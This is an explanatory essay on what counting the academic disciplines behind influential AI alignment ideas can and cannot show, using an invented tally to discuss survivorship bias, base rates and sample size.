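# What counting the disciplines behind AI alignment ideas can and cannot show about the value of outsiders

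## What a disciplinary tally counts and which questions it is asked to answer

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry back to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the one they really want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Much of the field now treats alignment as practical engineering of this sort.

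People disagree about whether machine-learning researchers can do that engineering by themselves. One popular way to argue about it is to make a disciplinary tally, by listing the ideas that have mattered most in alignment and counting them by the discipline each originator came from. The tally seems to show that the field should recruit more physicists, philosophers or economists if they contributed a good part of the list, and that it should stop looking outside machine learning if nearly all of the list came from there.

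### Why people disagree about outside disciplines

The case for drawing on many fields starts with how many of them bear on alignment. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* argues that any future AI will be a physical system that computes, communicates and is controlled under known physical laws, so existing theories of computation, communication and control already apply to it. The post lists dozens of relevant disciplines, including neuroscience, control theory, network theory, reliability engineering and cryptography. Because nobody can keep up with more than a handful of these, it recommends that different researchers know different ones deeply and bring them to shared projects, as scientists do at the Santa Fe Institute, an interdisciplinary research centre.

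A narrower argument is that alignment research has a gap. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) assesses 94 alignment papers with a rubric drawn from anthropology, philosophy and other social sciences, and concludes that the technical literature has not sufficiently examined what human values are and whose values count. If that is right, machine-learning researchers are taking for granted something that people in other fields study professionally.

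Funders have backed the idea. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The 60 winners work in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Among them, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of advanced AI. The institute says the breadth of the portfolio reflects its belief that progress needs many disciplines. "Belief" is a fair word, since the grants fund work that the winners have yet to do.

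People on the other side think alignment is a hard machine-learning problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) gives the fullest reasons in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He argues that current methods rely on human supervision, that people will not be able to supervise systems that outperform them, and that a fix has to work on real models. He says nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiment, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects the same of alignment. So he has little hope for abstract work on decision theory and much more for the machine-learning community, which he estimates at 100,000 people or more, compared with about 300 in alignment. Employers hire along similar lines. *Research Engineer*, a job advertisement from the safety organisation FAR.AI, requires significant experience in software engineering or applied machine learning, although an advertisement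 for engineers would be likely to require this anyway.

OpenAI has appealed to both social scientists and machine-learning experts for help with alignment, and the two appeals conflict less than they seem to because they describe different jobs. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) proposed experiments to find out how well people judge arguments. The experiments were based on debate, an alignment method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. People would play all the parts, and whoever ran the experiments would need no background in machine learning. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) dealt with training a model that nobody can reliably check. It called the alignment of superhuman systems "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and appealed for machine-learning experts, including those who had never worked on alignment. The company has since put £5.6m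 into the British programme.

A good deal of the wider dispute is like that. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three things that people mean by the word:

- Task Reliability: the system does what its developers or users want it to do.
- Social Judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends.
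- Takeover Avoidance: a very capable system does not pursue undesirable ends in the real world.

These meanings easily lead to different lists of useful disciplines. Someone who cares about social trends will want sociologists, while someone who wants a model to follow instructions may see no need for them. The meanings can even conflict. Jha and his co-authors give the example of reducing a model's false statements. People worried about misinformation see this as progress, but people worried about takeover may object that it makes the system more competent. A contribution that one camp considers influential might therefore be missing from the other camp's list.

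Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Anyone who compiles a tally by asking colleagues what mattered will therefore probably hear from only one of the two camps.

### An invented tally

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of this kind for alignment, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a list contains 20 influential contributions and outsiders produced 8 of them. The outsider share is then 8/20, or 40%.

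An insider here is a researcher whose main training is in machine learning, and an outsider is one whose main training is in another discipline, regardless of how long either has worked on alignment. Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 philosophy paper popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, is therefore an outsider, although he was writing about the problem when most academics still considered it fringe. An image-recognition specialist who answered OpenAI's 2023 appeal is an insider, even if they had never read an alignment paper. Other definitions are possible and would change the count, but this one at least matches what people are arguing about when they ask whether alignment needs other disciplines.

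### Four questions behind one percentage

People use a figure like the 40% to answer at least four questions.

1. What share of past entries did outsiders produce?
2. How productive was an outsider compared with an insider?
3. What would one more outsider add now?
4. Which disciplines will future advances need?

The past share comes directly from the tally, so anyone who accepts the list and the rule for sorting people has to accept 40%. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech estimates a related quantity, the contribution of academics.

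Comparing the productivity of outsiders and insiders requires knowing how many of each worked on alignment, which the tally leaves out. If outsiders made up a tenth of the people working on alignment and produced 40% of the entries, the average outsider was six times as productive as the average insider. If they made up four fifths and produced the same 40%, the average outsider was a sixth as productive.

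Past productivity also does not determine how much one more outsider would add, since it is an average over people who have already come, who may have brought most of what their discipline had to offer. The first economist to bring mechanism design to alignment might change how people think about it, while the thirtieth might mostly refine what the others did. Later arrivals could also add more than the first, if a lone economist has nobody to talk to and a group of ten makes progress. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* does not rely on the past record, but presents research areas that the institute chose because it thinks the AI safety community underrates them. This argument from neglect would be just as strong if outsiders had produced none of the 20 entries. John Wentworth's call in *The Field of AI Alignment* for recruits at roughly the level of a physics postdoc is also a claim about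 the next recruit.

Future need is a further question, because even a good estimate of what an outsider would add today concerns today's problems, and later systems may pose different ones. Aschenbrenner addresses this question when he predicts that alignment will advance as deep learning did, but his prediction rests on the record of deep learning in general, not on a count of alignment ideas. The work itself could also change greatly. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at scale. If machines take over much of the research, the useful human skills may be checking and directing it, and a list of who first thought of each idea is a poor guide to those skills.

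People usually slip from one question to another within a single sentence. Someone might say, for example, that the field should hire more physicists because outsiders gave it 40% of its best ideas. The speaker has a figure for outsiders' past share but has assumed the rest of the argument. The figure also doesn't support hiring physicists in particular, since it covers every discipline outside machine learning and may include no physicists.

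### The discipline of a person and the discipline of an idea

So far the invented tally has counted people by discipline. It could count ideas instead, and the results could differ. A machine-learning researcher who reads some neuroscience and bases a training method on it is an insider, but the idea comes from outside the field. If a physicist joins an AI company and works on improving a reward model, the component of RLHF that learns to predict human ratings, she is an outsider doing ordinary machine learning.

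Suppose the 20 invented entries divide as follows.

| | Idea from another discipline | Idea from machine learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Insider | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Of the 20 contributions, 8 (40%) came from outsiders and 9 (45%) drew on an outside idea, but only 5 appear in both counts. The share credited to outsiders is therefore 25% if a contribution must meet both criteria and 60% if either is enough.

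Real histories have this ambiguity too. As Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts, neuroscientists, psychologists and theoreticians introduced the first artificial neural networks before machine learning had a name. Researchers who train neural networks today use an idea that came partly from neuroscience, but that doesn't make them neuroscientists. Literature reviews often sort by idea without drawing attention to it. For example, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and recorded which academic subjects came up in the text. A count like that measures which subjects alignment papers draw on, and it would be the same if computer scientists had written all of them.

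Outside AI, there is a decent measurement of how far researchers' disciplines can differ from those of the work they cite. Italian professors must each place themselves in exactly one of 370 official fields, so their disciplines are unusually easy to look up. *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang, 2018) compared the authors' fields with the fields of the work they cited in 43,667 of these professors' publications. Its main index equals 1 when every reference is in one subject category, and rises as the references spread over more categories, more evenly, and over categories that are further apart.

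On average, the two approaches agree. The index averaged 2.95 for papers with one author, 3.32 for papers by several authors from the same field, and 3.86 for papers by authors from different fields. The agreement is much weaker for individual papers. The lowest and highest averages differ by only about half the standard deviation among the single-author papers. The three papers with the widest-ranging references each had a single author. The highest score, 18.8, belonged to a paper by the physicist Valerio Lucarini on the geometry of random tilings, which drew on 31 subject categories. About one in twenty of the papers by authors from different fields cited work from only one category.

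Abramo and colleagues studied Italian professors, not alignment researchers, and they acknowledge that citing a paper is weaker than using its idea. But a tally of 20 entries consists of individual, exceptional cases, so it is exposed to the kind of mismatch that averages out over thousands of cases.

The distinction matters most when someone wants to base a hiring plan on a tally. If researchers can learn ideas well from papers, a field can benefit from psychology by reading it, without hiring psychologists. *Who understands alignment anyway* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, argues roughly this about getting people to express what they want from a model. It says the relevant work is probably in psychophysics or decision science, and machine-learning researchers could probably find and use it without help from specialists in human-computer interaction. The post credits those specialists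 with a habit of seriously trying to understand the people a system is for, which is harder to pick up from a paper.

There is some evidence that skills of this kind do not transfer easily between disciplines. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human subjects. Technical researchers rated how far uncertainty about methods had held them back at an average of 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. The technical group also reported the least collaboration across disciplines. These are self-reports, mostly from people who had attended one conference, and researchers who are unsure of a method may still be able to learn it. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that insiders who can read about an experiment can also run one, and OpenAI's 2019 proposal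 depended on people who could run experiments.

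## How lists of influential ideas are made and what they leave out

The invented tally began with 20 contributions already on the list. Someone compiling a real one would have to find the contributions first, and by then could no longer see most of what people have tried in alignment. An idea reaches a list only if someone attempts it, it works well enough to publish, other researchers notice it, and the person making the list remembers it. Ideas drop out at every step, and there is no reason to expect them to drop out at random.

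A list of influential ideas can include only ideas that someone has worked on. If no linguist ever had the money or the inclination to work on alignment, the list will contain no linguistics, just as it would if linguistics had nothing to offer.

Most of the work that disappears before publication is work that failed. A researcher might spend a year adapting a tool from control theory, find that it doesn't work on language models, and move on without writing about it. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes the same loss among companies. Firms with unsuccessful strategies close or change course, and information about those strategies becomes scarce.

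Published ideas then need an audience. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, point out that researchers who study organisations mostly examine practices that spread widely, because those left more data. Similarly, an alignment method that a big laboratory adopts will lead to hundreds of papers, while an equally good one that three people used might lead to three. Finally, the list-maker has a limited memory and perhaps only 20 places to fill, so is more likely to include a contribution with a good story.

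### Judging from the successes alone

Survivorship bias is the error of judging from successes alone because the failures are no longer visible. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, worked out its consequences for business advice in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). One trivial example of his, reported by Krakovsky, is that all successful executives brush their teeth. Another came from a seminar on people who had founded several companies, where the speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support from sceptics. Denrell thought that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

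The same objection applies to stories about successful outsiders. Outsiders who wasted five years presumably ignored the field's assumptions too, so that alone may not explain why others found the answer, although people often say it does.

Denrell's main result is that a risky practice can look good among survivors even if it has no effect on average performance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose insiders and outsiders in alignment each complete 100 projects. Every insider project is worth 5 on some scale of usefulness. Half of the outsider projects are worth 10 and the other half are worth nothing, so their average is also 5. A list of only the projects worth at least 8 would have 50 entries, all by outsiders. Readers would probably conclude that outsiders do much better work, although a funder who picked projects at random would get the same average value from either group.

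This objection is somewhat weaker in research than in business. A bad strategy can bankrupt a company, while a failed alignment project mostly costs salaries and computing time, and everyone can use a successful method. A funder might therefore reasonably accept the risk and prefer the outsiders' uneven results, but would still need to know how many failures to expect for each success.

Political scientists discuss a closely related mistake, choosing cases by their outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined the claim that repressing workers helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied the fast-growing economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labour, and inferred that this had helped. Geddes scored developing countries' repression of workers from 1 (free unions and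 legal strikes) to 4 (banned or state-run unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among the East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often, and in the wider sample that included them, repression accounted for 7% of the variation and the relationship was slightly negative.

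The East Asian result matters for tallies because nobody meant to select countries for their growth. The countries were the ones East Asia specialists knew, but the region grew unusually fast, so choosing by region was nearly the same as choosing by success. A list-maker who takes entries from the best-known laboratories or from prize-winning papers makes a similar choice without intending to.

Random sampling doesn't necessarily help either. Geddes imagines a military innovation that sixteenth-century states had to adopt to avoid being conquered. Researchers could not learn its importance from a random sample of eighteenth-century states, because every surviving state would have it. A random sample of published alignment papers has the same problem if most failed ideas were never published.

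Selection can also hide a real difference. Suppose training in another discipline helps people produce important work. If only excellent work gets onto the list, the outsiders' entries may still look no better than the insiders', because the list leaves out the weaker work that would have shown the difference. So if the two groups scored equally on importance across the 20 entries, that would be weak evidence that background doesn't matter.

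None of this makes it wrong to study successes. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, the political scientists Collier and Mahoney note that arguments over selection bias often get stuck on what the right comparison is. A researcher can count the disciplines behind past entries without knowing about the failures, but to claim that outsiders were better at producing ideas, the researcher needs to know both the failures and the base rate, meaning the fraction of outsiders among everyone who tried.

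### Discoveries that almost happened

Some of the people missing from these lists nearly made a discovery that someone else is now famous for. Sen Chai, who studies innovation, interviewed scientists who had come close to discovering RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA switches off particular genes. Andrew Fire and Craig Mello identified the trigger in worms in 1998 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2006.

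Other biologists had already seen the effect several times. Around 1990, plant biologists added a pigment gene to petunias to deepen their colour, but got flowers that were partly or completely white. They called this co-suppression. In 1992, researchers saw something similar in fungi and called it quelling. Others saw it in worms in 1995 and in virus-infected plants in 1997. The two scientists who reported it in worms decided not to pursue it. One of them told Chai that they cared about using the effect, not about how it worked.

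*Near Misses in the Breakthrough Discovery Process* (2017), Chai's article on these interviews, gives three reasons why people missed the discovery: they failed to notice or recognise anomalies, resisted solutions that departed from accepted theory, and failed to make the link between research communities. The last failure was plain in the citations, where plant and fungus researchers formed one group and worm researchers another, each citing its own members but not the other group.

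A list of great biological discoveries would probably credit this one to two worm researchers and omit the plant scientists who had been puzzling over the effect for years. One of those plant scientists told Chai that in plants the 1998 result was the expected next step after ten years of work, and that two groups had reached it in the same year. Whether plant biology gets any credit depends a good deal on whom the list-maker knows.

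The near misses also make a tally weaker evidence about the people who do get credit. If several groups were close to a discovery, the discipline of whoever finished first was partly luck, and the discovery might have come only slightly later without them. In a list of originators, that discovery counts the same as an idea that nobody else would have had for decades.

In *On the Brink of a Breakthrough?*, Chai studied a single discovery, and people who recall events years later may make them seem tidier than they were. Chai suggests repeating the exercise on a list of Nobel discoveries. Still, most histories of breakthroughs cover only the winners and the people around them, so even one account of those who nearly made a discovery is useful. Nobody seems to have interviewed the people who nearly came up with influential alignment ideas.

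### How far unequal recognition can shift a share

The losses matter to an outsider share only if they fall unequally on outsiders and insiders. A simple model shows how much. Suppose outsiders made O contributions that deserve a place on the list and insiders made I. If each outsider contribution has a chance p of being listed and each insider contribution has a chance q, the list should contain about O × p outsider entries and I × q insider entries. Dividing one by the other gives:

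observed odds = true odds × (p ÷ q)

Odds here means the number of outsider entries for each insider entry. The odds in the invented tally are 8 to 12.

If the true ratio is 8 outsider contributions to 12 insider ones, but people notice outsider work half as often, perhaps because it appears in unfamiliar journals, the list will have 4 outsider entries for every 12 insider ones. The outsider share falls from 40% to 25%. If people instead notice both kinds of work equally but are twice as likely to remember a contribution with a striking origin story, such as a physicist entering the field and solving a problem, the bias can run the other way. If every outsider contribution has such a story and no insider one does, the ratio becomes 16 to 12 and the outsider share rises to 57%.

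In practice people see the list and have to work backwards to the truth, which reverses the corrections.

| Outsider's chance of being listed, relative to an insider's | Share on the list if the truth is 8 to 12 | True share if the list shows 8 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 25% | 57% |
| Equal | 40% | 40% |
| Twice | 57% | 25% |

A list that attributes 40% of its ideas to outsiders could come from a field where they did most of the important work, or from one where they did a quarter of it. Outsiders can be undercounted without anyone being prejudiced. Work has to be published, noticed and remembered, and the ratios at these steps multiply. If outsider work is a fifth less likely than insider work to get through each step, it is about half as likely to get through all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

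Uneven selection is less likely to explain a lopsided list than a close one. If outsiders have 1 entry in 20, their true share could be one half only if their contributions were one nineteenth as likely to be listed as insiders' contributions. If they have 8 entries in 20, their contributions would need to be only two thirds as likely to be listed. A tally is therefore least reliable when the two groups' counts are close, which is also when people are most likely to argue about it.

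The model is crude. It gives everyone in a group the same chance of recognition, although a famous physicist has a better chance than an unknown one. It also assumes there is a fact about which contributions deserve a place. Its main use is to identify what needs measuring. Nobody seems to have measured p ÷ q for alignment, and it is hard even to guess whether the ratio is above or below 1, because unfamiliar venues lower it and memorable stories raise it.

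### Lists made inside one community

There is better evidence about who works with whom. Roytburg's map of safety and ethics research started from 102,329 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to select the relevant ones. The study labelled papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed according to which keywords their work matched. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined two people with the same label, which is the study's measure of homophily.

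The separation also shows up in longer chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, only slightly above the 52.9% found with shuffled labels. Much of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as happens in most sciences.

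Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of contact, since people can read and remember work by researchers they have never written with. More than half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed label, so many used the vocabulary of both communities. Roytburg also left out journals, preprints and companies' technical reports, where much alignment research appears. The result makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that a list-maker on one side would overlook work on the other.

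How that would affect the outsider share depends on which community the outsiders contributed to. The safety and ethics communities each include people from several disciplines. Roytburg traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, but also includes philosophers among the origins of AI safety. Suppose each community produced 10 of the 20 invented contributions, and outsiders made 2 of the safety contributions and 6 of the ethics ones. The true share is still 8 in 20, or 40%. A safety researcher who knew nothing of the ethics work would report 20%, and an ethics researcher who knew nothing of the safety work would report 60%. If each remembered half of the other community's contributions, including half of those by outsiders, they would report 33% and 47%.

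Both researchers could be honest and know their own literature well, and asking more colleagues within the same community still wouldn't correct either figure. Combining lists from both communities would help with this split, but it wouldn't recover ideas that neither community had noticed, such as work in economics or biology that its authors never described as being about AI.

### An entry whose standing keeps changing

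The date of a list also matters, because alignment is a young field and a method's reputation can change within two or three years. One example is sparse autoencoders, a method from interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. They have roots in neuroscience, where researchers had proposed that the brain represents an image with a few active cells out of many, and in signal processing, where engineers had developed ways to write a signal as a sum of a few standard pieces. How far back to trace such roots is a separate problem.

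Sparse autoencoders were a response to a difficulty with neurons, the basic units of a neural network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activity using a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one concept. The 2023 work used a small, single-layer model, so a cautious list-maker might have waited to include the method.

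By 2024 there was much less reason to wait before listing sparse autoencoders among influential alignment ideas, and nearly anyone compiling such a list that year would have included them. Anthropic had released a demonstration version of Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and the model kept talking about the bridge. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, described sparse autoencoders as a powerful tool that people were already starting to use to monitor and steer models. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one on Meta's Llama 3 and used its features to change what the model wrote.

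In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where it could measure progress. Sparse autoencoders would still have belonged on a list of ideas that had shaped research, but they might not have belonged on a list of ideas that had made AI systems safer.

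In October 2026 Cammarata raised a more basic version of the objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons and had adopted tools such as sparse autoencoders to fix a problem that mostly did not exist. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence in 2019. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

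Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a companion post on safety applications, they found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

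In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each must keep active to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone studying a large model would therefore have far more to explain, even if each neuron made sense. This doesn't settle the separate question of whether a neuron has one job, so the two findings could both be right.

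In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described in *Interpretability team priorities update* how Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term project of breaking models down into interpretable components and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mainly cites urgent needs, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring models whose written reasoning reveals less than it used to. The company most associated with sparse autoencoders has therefore changed its priorities, though Lindsey's reasons are not a judgement on the method.

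Sparse autoencoders clearly belong on a list of influential ideas at the end of 2026 if "influential" means that other people built on the idea. Shone and Dunlap still name them among the learned features that many current interpretability tools rely on. The case for including them is weaker than it was in 2024 if "influential" means that the idea was right about how networks work, or that it made deployed systems safer.

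Removing one entry would change the invented tally only a little. Suppose sparse autoencoders were one of the 4 entries in which insiders used an idea from another discipline. Without that entry, the share of ideas from other disciplines falls from 9 in 20 (45%) to 8 in 19 (42%). The share of entries by outsiders rises from 8 in 20 (40%) to 8 in 19 (42%), even though the number of outsider entries stays the same. The changes could be larger because related entries tend to gain or lose their places together. If 3 of those 4 entries depended on the same view of neural networks and all 3 lost their places, the share of ideas from other disciplines would fall to 6 in 17 (35%), and the share of entries by outsiders would rise to 8 in 17 (47%).

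Ideas can also regain prominence after a list is made. In 2023 a list-maker would have had good reason to leave out research on individual neurons, which is prominent again in 2026. One commenter under the DeepMind post argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. A list-maker could wait ten years for reputations to settle before including an idea, but for alignment in 2026 that would exclude every method in this story and most of the field's work on large language models.

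## Comparing contributors with everyone who tried

Suppose a list-maker had corrected for all of those losses, and the 20 hypothetical contributions were the ones that deserved a place on the list. The 40% outsider share would then be accurate, but judging how productive outsiders had been would still require the base rate, which is the share of outsiders among everyone who tried.

### From a share to a rate ratio

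Let s be the outsider share, and let q now stand for the base rate, the fraction of outsiders among everyone who worked on the problem. If N people worked on alignment and the list has E entries, then qN outsiders produced sE entries between them, or sE ÷ qN each. The insiders produced (1 − s)E ÷ (1 − q)N each. Dividing the outsiders' average by the insiders' average gives the rate ratio:

rate ratio = (s ÷ q) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − q))

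A ratio of 1 means the two groups were equally productive per person, and a ratio of 2 means the average outsider produced twice as many entries as the average insider. Because E and N cancel, the calculation requires an estimate of the share of people in the field who are outsiders, but not of the field's total size, for which only rough estimates exist.

| Outsiders among everyone who worked on alignment | Rate ratio if outsiders produced 8 of 20 entries |
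|---|---|
| 20% | 2.67 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.44 |

Two people can agree on every entry in the tally and still recommend opposite hiring policies, because they make different unstated assumptions about how many people from each discipline tried to contribute.

Disputing individual entries on the list changes the answer slowly. With a base rate of 20%, bringing the ratio down from 2.67 to 1 would mean reassigning half of the outsiders' 8 entries to insiders. Doubling the base rate to 40% would have the same effect, and someone who guesses the base rate from the people they know could easily be wrong by that much.

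### High rates and small shares

Nobody seems to have both numbers for alignment, but something close exists for AI research that touches on social questions. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from their earlier publications and sorted the papers by type of team. Some teams had only computer scientists and engineers, while others included social scientists or humanities scholars, natural or medical scientists, or both.

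They then trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences and used it to find sentences about ethical values or social issues in each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. The collection includes both papers that raised social questions and papers that ignored them, so it has the denominator that a list of influential ideas lacks.

Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars were the most likely to ask a societal research question. They asked one in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for computer-science-only teams. On average, 20.9% of the sentences in their papers were societal, compared with 7.8% for computer-science-only teams, a rate ratio of about 2.7. Yet the share of all societal sentences from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024, while the share from computer-science-only teams rose from 49.0%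 to 71.2%. The remaining teams' share stayed at about 25%.

A group's share depends on its rate and on how much it writes, and teams with social scientists came to write a smaller fraction of the papers. If the ratio of 2.7 had held in both years and papers were equally long, these teams would have written roughly one paper for every five by computer-science-only teams in 2014, and one for every fifty in 2024. The real fall was probably less steep, because computer-science-only teams also became more interested in social questions.

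Someone might conclude from the shares alone that social scientists had little left to add, or from the rates alone that they dominated the subject. The rate would matter more to a funder choosing between two teams, while a historian asking who wrote this literature would want the share.

Markus and colleagues contradict themselves on how common each type of team was. They say in their text that interdisciplinary teams wrote about 75% of papers, but in a chart caption they describe computer-science-only teams as the majority in every year. The caption is almost certainly right, and the 75% is probably the share of papers by computer-science-only teams. If those teams had written only a quarter of the papers, their low rate of societal sentences would have given them at most about 17% of all such sentences. If they wrote three quarters, they would have produced between 53% and 65%, which fits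 the reported rise in their share from 49.0% to 71.2%.

The gap in the rate of societal sentences also shrinks in a fairer comparison, from 13.1 percentage points to 5.6 when year, subfield, team size and article length are held constant. The same could happen in alignment. If outsiders mostly worked on a topic where important ideas were easy to find because few people had looked, they would seem more productive than insiders in general, even if they did no better than the insiders working on that topic.

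The measure is also lenient. Annotators were instructed to count a sentence as societal even if it only mentioned political tweets as data, so a high rate shows that a team wrote about society but not that it influenced anyone.

### Who counts as having tried

Using the formula for alignment requires deciding whom to count when calculating q. People who published are the easiest to find. Suppose there were 100 of them and 30 were outsiders. The base rate is then 30%, and with 8 entries in 20 the rate ratio is 1.56. Now suppose another 100 people worked on alignment for a while and left without publishing, and 70 of those were outsiders. Counting everyone who tried raises the base rate to 50% and lowers the ratio to 0.67.

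The ratio based on published researchers has survivorship bias, this time in the denominator, which leaves out people who tried and quit before publishing. It is hard to guess whether this makes outsiders or insiders look better, because both have reasons to leave. A physicist who gets stuck can go back to physics, and a machine-learning researcher can usually find a well-paid job building AI products.

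Lists of published researchers also have gaps. Commenters on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of papers about making very powerful AI safe, thought it leaned towards organisations that specialise in safety. One pointed out that it left out work by Zico Kolter's research group on verifying neural networks, although it included similar work by others. Such an omission distorts the ratio if the tally of ideas and the base rate follow different rules. If the tally can include an idea from Kolter's group, the base rate should count everyone in the group who worked on such problems, including those whose projects failed.

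Counting people also ignores how long they stayed. If each of the 100 outsiders in the example above stayed for two years and each of the 100 insiders for four, outsiders supplied 200 of the 600 researcher-years, or a third. They were then a third more productive than insiders per year of work (a ratio of 1.33), even though they were a third less productive per person. The per-person figure is more useful to a fellowship that pays to bring people into the field, and the per-year figure is more useful to a laboratory that pays annual salaries.

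The base rate also has to come from the period in which people produced the entries, which matters a lot in a field that has grown as fast as alignment. Suppose the field had 300 researchers in 2022, 90 of them outsiders, and gained 300 more by 2025, only 30 of them outsiders. The base rate would have fallen from 30% to 20%. If all 20 entries date from 2022 or earlier, the right ratio is about 1.56. Using the 2025 base rate would give 2.67, which overstates outsiders' productivity because it counts the many insiders who arrived after the work was done.

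Even an up-to-date tally would have some of this problem, since newcomers join the denominator at once but need time to produce anything. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an analysis by MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, shows the delay. In a cohort that had had about two years to publish, 26 of 42 fellows had at least one publication, compared with 12 of 87 in a cohort that had had about six months. Influence takes even longer than publication. One way around this is to count only people who joined at least a few years before the list's closing date.

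### How many entries it takes

Even if we knew the base rate exactly, 20 entries would be a small sample. As a record of the past, 8 out of 20 is exactly 40%, but a claim about productivity treats the entries as evidence of an underlying tendency. With slightly different luck, the same people might have produced 6 outsider entries, or 11.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of underlying proportions that fit a count reasonably well. For 8 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The rate ratio could therefore be anything from 1.1 to 6.3 at a base rate of 20%, from 0.4 to 2.4 at 40%, and from 0.2 to 1.1 at 60%. At the 40% base rate, the tally is compatible with outsiders being anywhere from less than half to more than twice as productive as insiders.

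If the base rate is 30%, a list needs about 67 entries to distinguish outsiders being twice as productive as insiders from the two groups being equally productive. Outsiders should produce about 46% of the entries in the first case and about 30% in the second. The figure of 67 assumes the usual conventions, which accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

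With only 20 entries, someone applying the same standard would detect the twofold difference about 28% of the time and a fourfold difference about 84% of the time. A short tally will therefore usually miss a twofold difference, which would still matter to a funder.

These figures assume that the entries are independent, but real ones often are not. One research group may produce several, or several may depend on the same view of neural networks, as in the sparse autoencoder example. If each person contributed three entries, a tally would need about 200 entries to be as informative as 67 independent ones. Alignment may not have 200 contributions that many people would call influential. A list-maker who lowered the bar to reach 200 would learn who does publishable work, which is useful but doesn't show who does influential work.

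### What the workforce data record

A base rate for alignment requires data on everyone who has worked in the field, including people who left and people whose work led to nothing. Several data sets exist, but they give better information about the number of people in the field than about their characteristics.

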